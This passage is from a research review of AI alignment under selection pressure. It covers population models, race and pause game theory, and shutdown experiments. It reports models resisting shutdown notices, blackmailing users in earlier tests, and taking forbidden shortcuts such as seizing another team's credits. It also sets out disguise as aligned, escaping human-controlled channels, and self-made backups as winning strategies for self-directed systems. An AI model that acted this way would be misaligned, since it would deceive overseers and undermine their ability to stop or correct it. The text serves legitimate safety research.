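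Benefits that everyone shares do not promote alignment in this model. If a lineage makes people richer and they respond by buying more AI of every kind, its rivals gain as much as it does without spending resources on helping people, so they outgrow it. The same happens if *s* is one half, because people then help both kinds of copy equally. Cowen was right that people's preferences belong in the model, but those preferences matter only if people can tell which systems deserve their help.

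If people direct their help well enough, rewards in normal times can make alignment pay for itself. Selection favours a fully aligned lineage whenever:

(2s − 1) × reward ≥ cost of alignment

With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, the reward has to be at least 12.5% of a copy's normal growth.

Alignment can survive even without such rewards, because people can help an aligned lineage recover from a failure that all its copies share. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of cycles, alignment reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people always help the aligned copies, and the lineage can't restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage dies at the first failure, while a fully aligned one recovers but grows more slowly in every normal cycle.

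A lineage does best with 20% aligned copies. It gives up only 2% of its growth in normal cycles and has enough aligned copies to start again after a failure. Over 50 cycles with one failure, it ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

When people provide only restoration, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours this share of aligned copies:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

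Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the cost of alignment, and *k* is the lineage's own restoration capacity divided by what people provide. A negative result means no copy is aligned, and a result above 1 means every copy is. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. People's mistakes reduce the aligned share because some self-directed copies get help without bearing the cost of alignment. The lineage's own capacity also reduces it because a lineage that can recover alone needs insurance less.

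With the same numbers as before, lowering people's accuracy from 100% to 95% reduces the aligned share from 20% to about 15%. Below about 85.5% accuracy, selection favours zero alignment, even if the lineage depends entirely on people. Perfect accuracy doesn't help either once the lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as people can.

These thresholds assume that the copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help people while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite case, where all the copies act alike in any one cycle. The lineage then can't spread its risk across copies that behave differently, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the same example, people would need 99.4% accuracy to support alignment. Even with perfect accuracy, alignment would disappear once the lineage could restore itself 0.6% as well as people can. Copies of one model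 often behave alike, so the thresholds for independent copies may be too optimistic.

If researchers reduced the safety tax from 10% to 2%, independent copies and perfect targeting would support a fully aligned lineage instead of one that is 20% aligned. Work on agents that lowers the safety tax therefore reduces how strongly the environment must favor alignment.

### How the advantage can disappear

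A lineage can also protect itself against failures by making its own backups. Suppose people's accuracy is 95%, and their help after a failure is enough to replace a copy. A copy that spends 10% of its resources on alignment then gains an average of 0.9 extra copies after a failure. If spending the same 10% on backups gains it more than 0.9, selection favours backups and eliminates alignment. A coordinated shutdown counts as a failure, so backups that work without human help are a form of self-preservation.

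Alignment can disappear even if the technology stays the same. When people have a fixed capacity to restore AI systems, each copy gets less help as the number of copies grows. If a lineage's own capacity to restore a copy starts at 5% of what people provide, a roughly fourfold increase in the AI population reduces human help per copy enough to raise that ratio to 20%, the threshold at which alignment is lost. The loss is permanent if the lineage can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures may shrink the population enough for alignment to return.

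People may also stop directing their help. Checking how AI systems behave takes time and money, while the benefits of better-behaved systems can reach everyone. When they do, the people who check have fewer descendants in Lo and Zhao's model than those who don't, and the habit dies out. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the habit can spread, but only once enough people have it. In the running example, at least 71% of people must direct their help perfectly, with the rest helping at random, before selection favours any alignment, so a smaller group would spend time and money on checking without any benefit.

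Treating this habit as an inherited human trait suggests that it would take human generations to decline, but companies could give it up much faster. A company that audits its AI suppliers pays the full cost of the audit, while its competitors also get the improved products.

Growing reliance on AI weakens control in a similar way. People who keep the ability to manage without AI are at a disadvantage in normal times and benefit only when AI systems fail. As failures become rarer, fewer people keep that ability, and there may be too few of them left to restrict AI systems effectively.

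Selection may also favour some alignment, but less than people need. If a self-directed copy harms people as much as an aligned copy helps them, and AI's influence keeps growing as it becomes more common, people need at least half of all copies to be aligned. In the running example, selection never favours more than 20%.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of values from ranges they chose for illustration, and selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised that share to 36.4%. Nobody has good estimates of how often shared failures happen or how accurately people direct their help, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that people will survive.

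If AI systems depend completely on people for restoration, people gain some protection. As the human population shrinks, the AI systems become more exposed to failures. Each failure then shrinks the AI population more, which reduces the harm it does and prevents the human population from falling to zero. This gives people a reason to keep control of restoration, even if selection won't produce all the alignment they want.

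### Why strong penalties can favour disguise

People can also act directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a penalty:

- Self-directed systems make no attempt to change or hide.
- Compliant systems give up 10% of their growth to help people.
- Disguised systems remain self-directed but give up 15% of their growth to look aligned.
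- Escaping systems give up 20% to copy themselves outside the channels that people control.

Evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant systems and never penalise disguised or escaping ones. The table gives each type's growth factor as a fraction of what a self-directed system would have without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Disguised | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
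| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance is the fastest-growing strategy only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. A weaker penalty leaves self-direction advantageous. A stronger one puts compliant systems at a disadvantage to disguised ones, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, while the handicap from a disguise doesn't grow with the penalty.

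A regulator who sees misbehaviour and raises the penalty may therefore make things worse. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 5%, or halving the cost of compliance, would remove the upper limit, so that even the maximum penalty favoured compliance. But if a disguise costs less than compliance, no penalty favours compliance. These results assume that the disguise always succeeds. If evaluators sometimes detected it, strong penalties would be less risky.

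If the restrictions succeed but people later lift them or can no longer enforce them, and people then help all systems equally, aligned systems decline relative to self-directed ones in every normal cycle. With a 5% disadvantage per cycle, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of its original value after 50 cycles.

The decline can be hard to see at first. A population that is 99% aligned when the restrictions end is still 88% aligned after 50 cycles, but only 37% after 100. Someone who checked at 50 cycles might conclude that the restrictions had solved the problem.

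Alignment would last if all less aligned systems were gone when the restrictions ended and no new ones appeared later. This is Bostrom's option of preventing unwanted variants. Otherwise, if developers adopted an agent-side remedy only because of the restrictions, it would need continued support or a safety tax close to zero to last.

### Choosing between a task and a rule

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, models an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the main example, all copies of the agent face the same choice. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that make the rewarded choice produce successors, and the rest leave none.

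A single copy has the best chance if it always completes the task, because it succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five generations on average. If a share *f* of the copies completes the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate depends on:

0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

The lineage grows fastest when *f* is 0.8, meaning that 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Selection favours some rule-following here even though any single copy is more likely to succeed by completing the task.

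The result depends on all copies facing the same outcome. If the outcome varied independently from copy to copy, the lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. If all copies shared the same outcome in half of generations, the best share of copies completing the task would be 88%. The result also depends on the all-or-nothing consequences, because a lineage that lost only some of its copies after a wrong choice would have less need to hedge.

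To apply this to shutdown, suppose the rule is to stop when told, even if the task is unfinished. If people never reward carrying on, the fastest-growing lineage is one that always stops. But if the environment even occasionally copies only the systems that carried on, a lineage that always stops dies out the first time this happens. In this model, a perfectly corrigible lineage survives only if its copies never all face such an environment at once.

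Developers could create such an occasion by accident. Brennan and colleagues consider an automated test that checks only whether an agent completed its task. If developers copy the agents that score best, selection favours agents that complete the task regardless of the rule. This is true whatever objectives the designers gave the agents, because the test selects only on behaviour. A good score also doesn't show how an agent will behave when people start to care about the rule.

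If an agent with fixed weights for the task and the rule gives any weight to the task, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. In a numerical example, people never reward breaking an important rule, and the designer chooses the weights that best fit people's judgments. The agent still breaks a rule of importance 2.5 more often than not once the task's value exceeds 3.4. An agent that weighed a shutdown instruction against its task in this way would become less likely to obey as the task became more valuable. Giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, as Benavoli and colleagues proposed, would avoid this.

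Agents can instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. The agent in their model starts as if it had already seen each choice rewarded once, then completes the task with this probability:

(1 + times people rewarded the task) / (2 + times the situation arose)

With enough experience, an AI system's behaviour matches what people reward, and the system learns absolute rules as well as compromises. If people never reward breaking a rule, the chance of a violation approaches zero without reaching it.

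The same flexibility lets a bad environment undo the lesson. An agent that has met a situation 1,000 times among people who never reward breaking the rule needs 1,000 encounters in a task-only test before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But the first violation will more likely than not appear within 37 encounters if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, and within four if the evaluator checks 100 copies each time. An agent that gives extra weight to recent experience forgets even faster. If each encounter moves its behaviour 10% of the way towards the latest outcome, seven encounters in the test can outweigh any amount of earlier learning.

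A built-in prohibition can't weaken this way, because experience never changes it. It suits cases where a single violation would end the whole deployment. But an agent with a mistaken prohibition can't learn that the prohibition is wrong, and its lineage dies out if the environment ever rewards only the forbidden action.

For a prohibition to work, every successor also has to inherit it unchanged. Brennan and colleagues assume that copies inherit behaviour faithfully, but in Ely and Szentes's model economy, small copying errors are enough to destroy a good design.

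### Tests that miss harmful beliefs

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied what happens when alignment test scores determine which models spread. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal (its effect on the model's score) and a true value (its effect on the world). A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation.

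The share of beliefs that end up deceptive depends mostly on how closely the test signal tracks the true value. It is about 35% when the two are unrelated and zero when they match perfectly. Without mutation, stronger selection changes the final share very little, so improving the test reduces deception more than choosing the top scorers more strictly.

In later versions, Eicher drew beliefs from separate benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The final figure may exaggerate the effect of selection, because harmful beliefs from the other groups also count as deceptive if they raise the score.

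Eicher then tried several changes, separately and together:

- Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change scores, and it lowered the models' average true value.
- Improving the evaluator's ability to recognise harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but scores also fell. True value rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
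- Combining both changes with mutation, which introduces new beliefs into each generation, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while scores stayed about the same.

Eicher concluded that no single intervention was enough. That conclusion depends on counting a lower test score as a drawback, since a developer whose models score worse may lose customers. Someone who cared only about deception could reasonably count the better evaluator as a success on its own. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

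Mutation helps in the simulation, which is perhaps surprising because copying errors cause the damage in Ely and Szentes's economy. It gives a good evaluator new beliefs to choose from. Without it, the population can only reshuffle the models it started with, and if all of them hold some deceptive beliefs, no test can remove those beliefs. For an agent-side remedy, this suggests that variation between versions is useful when developers can recognise improvements but risky otherwise.

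A model's true value has no direct effect on copying in Eicher's simulation, so a model that harms its users spreads just as well as one that helps them if both get the same score. Cowen expected people to favour the systems that please them. Real customers would probably abandon some harmful models whatever their scores, but only after noticing the harm.

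## Game-theory models of AI races and agreements to slow them

Developers and governments compete too, and a developer in a hurry may release a system without checking whether it resists shutdown. Researchers use game-theory models to study how much care rivals take when each responds to the others, and whether an agreement to slow down can last.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

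A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows even its own capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Since winning is worth 0.8, it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because in the half of races it would have won anyway, its system is now slightly less likely to work. It therefore cuts its safety, and so does its rival, until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own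 choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%. In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose:

safety level = µ / (*e* × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
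| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows its rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. A higher µ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than haste. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

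### When penalties help

Evolutionary models do not assume that developers calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers who take no safety precautions work faster than those who take every precaution, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of a setback, and the prize is much larger than any income along the way. Earnings per round are measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs. Two safe teams each earn 0.5, while two unsafe teams each earn 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so it earns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the safe team earns nothing. Unsafe development spreads even though both teams would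 do better if both were safe.

Whether this conflict arises depends on the risk of a setback. With the same speed advantage, there are three zones:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off on average.
- Between 33% and 78%, it spreads although developers would be better off if all were safe.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

For a speed advantage *s*, the low-risk zone ends at 1 − 1/*s* and the middle zone ends at 1 − 1/(3*s*). Penalties are useful only in the middle zone. In the low-risk zone, they slow work that benefits developers.

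But welfare in this model means the developers' average payoff. If the risk is 20%, unsafe teams earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as safe ones. If one unsafe race in five ends in a disaster that also hurts outsiders, safe development is better overall once the harm to outsiders from each disaster exceeds two-thirds of the prize. A penalty that counts as over-regulation in the model is then justified. An AI system that resists shutdown could easily do that much harm.

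The length of the race also matters, because a longer race spreads the prize over more rounds. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, far more than the income, but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million. In the longer race, safe developers do better if unsafe ones face enough risk of setbacks or detection. A slowdown that postponed the prize while developers kept selling their current products might have a similar effect.

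*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. This reduces unsafe development in the middle zone, even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. However, safe teams that leave the punishing to others can allow unsafe teams to return. Where the risk is low, penalties that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress useful work. Rewards for safe teams avoid that problem but usually reduce unsafe development less in the middle zone. Han and colleagues therefore preferred rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

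Voluntary pledges are a way to avoid penalising everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which teams can promise each other to develop safely, and only those that break the promise face a penalty. If one team refuses to pledge, the other develops unsafely too. In the example with a 60% risk, two teams that keep their pledge earn 0.5 each, while a team that refuses earns only 0.3. A team that pledges and cheats would earn 0.6, so the penalty has to remove that advantage. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each, so they have no reason to pledge. Pledges therefore avoid penalising useful work without requiring a regulator to estimate the risk, but the teams still ignore harm to outsiders.

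Bad publicity might also act as a penalty. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that media coverage can make safe development spread, unless the reporting is too unreliable or safety is too expensive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most evolutionary models assume a winner-takes-all race, while several advanced AI products might coexist. If so, a developer would lose less by falling behind and feel less pressure to cut corners on safety.

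People in a laboratory race responded more to their rivals than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long. The maximum chance of losing their winnings was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were about as likely to choose the unsafe step at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind encouraged it. These are exploratory analyses of a game with small stakes, but they suggest that warning developers about risk may be less effective than showing them that their rivals are being careful.

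### When developers can slow down by themselves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examined why companies race when a disaster would ruin them all. In an illustrative scenario, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would extend this to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

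Each lab hopes to win a commercial prize and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore delays another month only if doing so cuts cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would delay another month for a cut of 0.0025.

If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring more safety work without capping speed also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

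In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can either race or keep capability from outrunning safety.

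At low risk, pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing. At high risk, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the boundaries are:

lower boundary = (1 − *g*)(α − β), upper boundary = (1 − *g*)α

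Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top development speed, α is how strongly a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is how strongly that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If α is 2 and β is 1, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 when safety advances at half the top speed, and at a rate of 0.1 when it advances at 90% of the top speed. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting.

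In the middle range, one strategy for sustaining pacing is to keep to the safe speed until the other firm exceeds it, then race forever. Hidden progress weakens this strategy because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing in this range lasts only if new capabilities become visible soon enough.

Publishing AI capabilities without an agreement to slow down might make a race more dangerous, but the same information could help hold an agreement together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond later, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to take more risks. Firms that keep watching each other can respond if one breaks an agreement, which gives each a reason to keep to it.

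### What makes an agreement between two powers self-enforcing

Researchers disagree about which game best describes an AI race between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead describes a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if the other does too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), either game can arise, depending mainly on how bad leaders think it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system.

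In a simplified model, two equal states each value a safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 0. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that each state values at −*C*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that races alone always finishes first. If the other state pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so racing is better only when *C* is below about 2.3.

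Even if *C* is 4, a state that expects its rival to race will also race, because it faces the catastrophe either way and racing at least gives it a chance to win. It will pause if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause, so verification doesn't have to be perfect, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would lower a state's confidence that its rival will pause.

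In races between unequal states, Roussel and colleagues find cases where a cautious leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses even without trusting the other.

An agreement is self-enforcing if neither side gains by breaking it, even without an outside authority to punish a breach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the conditions for a pause between two powers. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other cheats. The agreement can then hold if:

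- both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, as they do here (2.5 against 1);
- each would restart development if it caught the other cheating, which is credible because racing is better than waiting (1 against 0.6);
- the chance of catching a cheat in time is at least 32%, so that cheating is worth no more than 2.5 on average;
- monitoring costs each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

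"In time" means before the cheat overtakes. The follower in this example needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors then have to find cheating faster, which costs more. If inspections cost 27 for each expected discovery per month, the condition for deterring the follower is:

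27 × 0.383 / (months available to respond) ≤ 1.5

The 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), which measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring costs 0.86 at the start but would cost 1.80 after two years, which is more than either country gains, so neither would pay for it. The agreement can last until month 18.9, when the response time falls to 6.9 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research extends it to month 25.5, because this makes cooperation safer and more valuable. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the original monitoring cost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly assesses agreements by how much the first side to defect would gain,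 and favours verification that prevents a large lead.

The exact dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first.

The threat to restart can also fail when a race is too dangerous. Gan tried the scenario's own figure of an 80% risk of catastrophe for a race that begins at the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than answer a breach by racing, so its threat does not deter the other power. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, so the agreement has to last until then without it. Monitoring then becomes too expensive after month 10.4.

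### Weaker selection and more time

Slowing a race can weaken selection for careless designs. A developer that is less afraid of losing gives up less by accepting the safety tax, so designs that skip it have less of an advantage. But an agreement that only delays each new generation may leave that advantage unchanged. In the earlier population model, if each round took twice as long, systems that resist shutdown would make up half of the population after 16 years instead of eight, but they would still take over. To stop them, the agreement would have to remove their advantage, for example by making every developer bear the same safety tax. During a pause in training, customers can also still choose among the systems already on sale.

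The chess robot's reasoning doesn't depend on how fast its makers work. If a pause made people more willing to switch systems off, raising the chance of shutdown from one in five to one in two, the robot would give up as many as 500 games to stay on, instead of 200. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a game between people and an advanced AI system. In that game, no stable peace is possible if the system expects to do at least as well by seizing control, and its incentive to do so is stronger if it expects people to attack.

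A pause can keep systems too weak to act on such reasoning, but only until development resumes. The lasting benefit comes from the agent-side work done during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Suppose development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and developers first pause for a year while existing systems pose a risk of 1% a month. If safety research continues during the pause, the total risk falls to about 43%. If it stops, the total rises to about 78%, because the pause has only added a year of exposure. For the same reason, even a common rule no longer favours delay when Gan removes safety learning from the model of competing labs.

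The model treats all safety research alike, but much of it might do nothing about reasoned drives. For example, a year spent making chatbots more polite would not change the chess robot's calculation. The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If it does, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, and that country learns about safety half as fast as the leader, the risk is 79%.

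If an agreement to pause research breaks down, the race can resume faster than before. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. Development that would have taken 18 months at the start takes only 6.5 months after a two-year pause, which leaves less time to test each system or correct mistakes. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep that time from shrinking.

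Selection for careless designs would also return if an agreement broke. The first developers to leave would probably be those least willing to accept the safety tax, and they would have a head start. If other developers behaved like the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, they would cut corners too. They might also drop any agent-side methods discovered during the pause that had a high safety tax. An agreement that eventually broke would therefore help most if it had given researchers time to find a method with a low one.

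## Experiments on shutdown and self-preservation in single models

Most experiments on shutdown use large language models, which can run commands on a computer when they work as agents. If such a model carries on after an instruction to stop, it may have worked out that stopping would keep it from its goal, training may have left it with a habit of continuing, or unclear instructions may have led it to misjudge what people wanted. The most useful tests vary the circumstances enough to tell these explanations apart.

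### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, published the best-known shutdown test in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

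In that version, nobody had told the models to allow a shutdown. An instruction to allow it reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and about 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

ScienceAlert reports that eight of the thirteen models resisted shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials without the instruction to allow it, and six did with the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless the researchers told them to avoid it. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt. Grok 4's rate rose from 72% to 97%. The system prompt holds standing instructions that should outrank whatever a user types, so an agent that carefully weighed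 its instructions by their authority would have resisted less.

Palisade's spokesperson, Petr Lebedev, gave ScienceAlert two explanations. He imagined a robot fetching coffee, which looks both ways before crossing the road because it can't deliver the coffee if a car hits it. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess-playing robot. Lebedev also said that reinforcement learning teaches models to get past obstacles, and that a shutdown notice may be just another obstacle. In that case the behaviour is a habit that training selected. Some models said they had resisted to finish the maths, but a model with such a habit might well give the same explanation.

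*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. Without advance instructions, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Telling it in advance to allow shutdown raised this to 84%. Compliance reached 100% when the team said that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained what the model had to do to allow it.

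It stayed at 100% when the team added that the shutdown would wipe the model and a newer one would replace it. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. It raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the failures with one, which were fewer.

A thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team didn't claim that its wording would work in other settings. Palisade's own clarified instructions had not eliminated resistance. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that any instruction, however firm, is only one of the things a model weighs. It adds that a model's output does nothing until the program running the model acts on it. This supports Carey's argument for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't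 depend on the agent's cooperation.

In another experiment, the team sent the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Google DeepMind treats this as evidence against an innate survival drive. But the result also follows from Omohundro's argument, since a chess robot with no games left to play loses nothing when someone unplugs it.

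A reader commenting on the post made the related objection that the models may see that avoiding shutdown would help them but care more about following an explicit instruction, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might be useful. One of the authors replied that the results show at most "narrow" reasoning about the task at hand, and give no sign that training has taught models to preserve themselves in general. The reader answered that narrow reasoning is enough for concern, because a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

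Unclear instructions and reasoning about goals can both be part of the explanation. The original instructions didn't specify whether the maths or the shutdown took priority, and the models that resisted may have decided by working out what the maths required. Clearer instructions removed this conflict, so the experiment can't show what a model would do if it cared about something else more than its instructions. Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

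### Shortcuts that help with a task

Other tests used more dramatic situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from the previous year in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Such scenarios can read like fiction, so it is hard to tell whether a model is showing its usual tendencies or playing a role.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) therefore tested ten models on seven routine computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving an AI training run before a scheduled shutdown. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the shutdown. An automatic check of the computer's final state showed whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Each model did eight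 versions of every job, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The rate also depended heavily on the version of the job:

| Version of the job | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
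| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The agents rarely took a shortcut that didn't help, even with permission, which suggests that they were responding to whether a shortcut was useful. This is consistent with reasoning about goals, but also with a trained habit of trying something else when the first method fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used AI models to review the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the approved procedure first.

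Confusion probably explains fewer of these cases than in the maths test. In 69 of the 83, the agent had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits before it acted, although this doesn't prove that it understood them. In one job, the approved procedure was blocked and the budget was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

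The researchers then tried three remedies on the two Gemini models: a general reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, a specific rule in the instructions, and an approved way to report the problem. They used the three jobs with the most shortcuts and blocked the approved procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a remedy and in 4 of 18 with each remedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped taking shortcuts, but Gemini 3 Flash still took them in at least a third of its runs.

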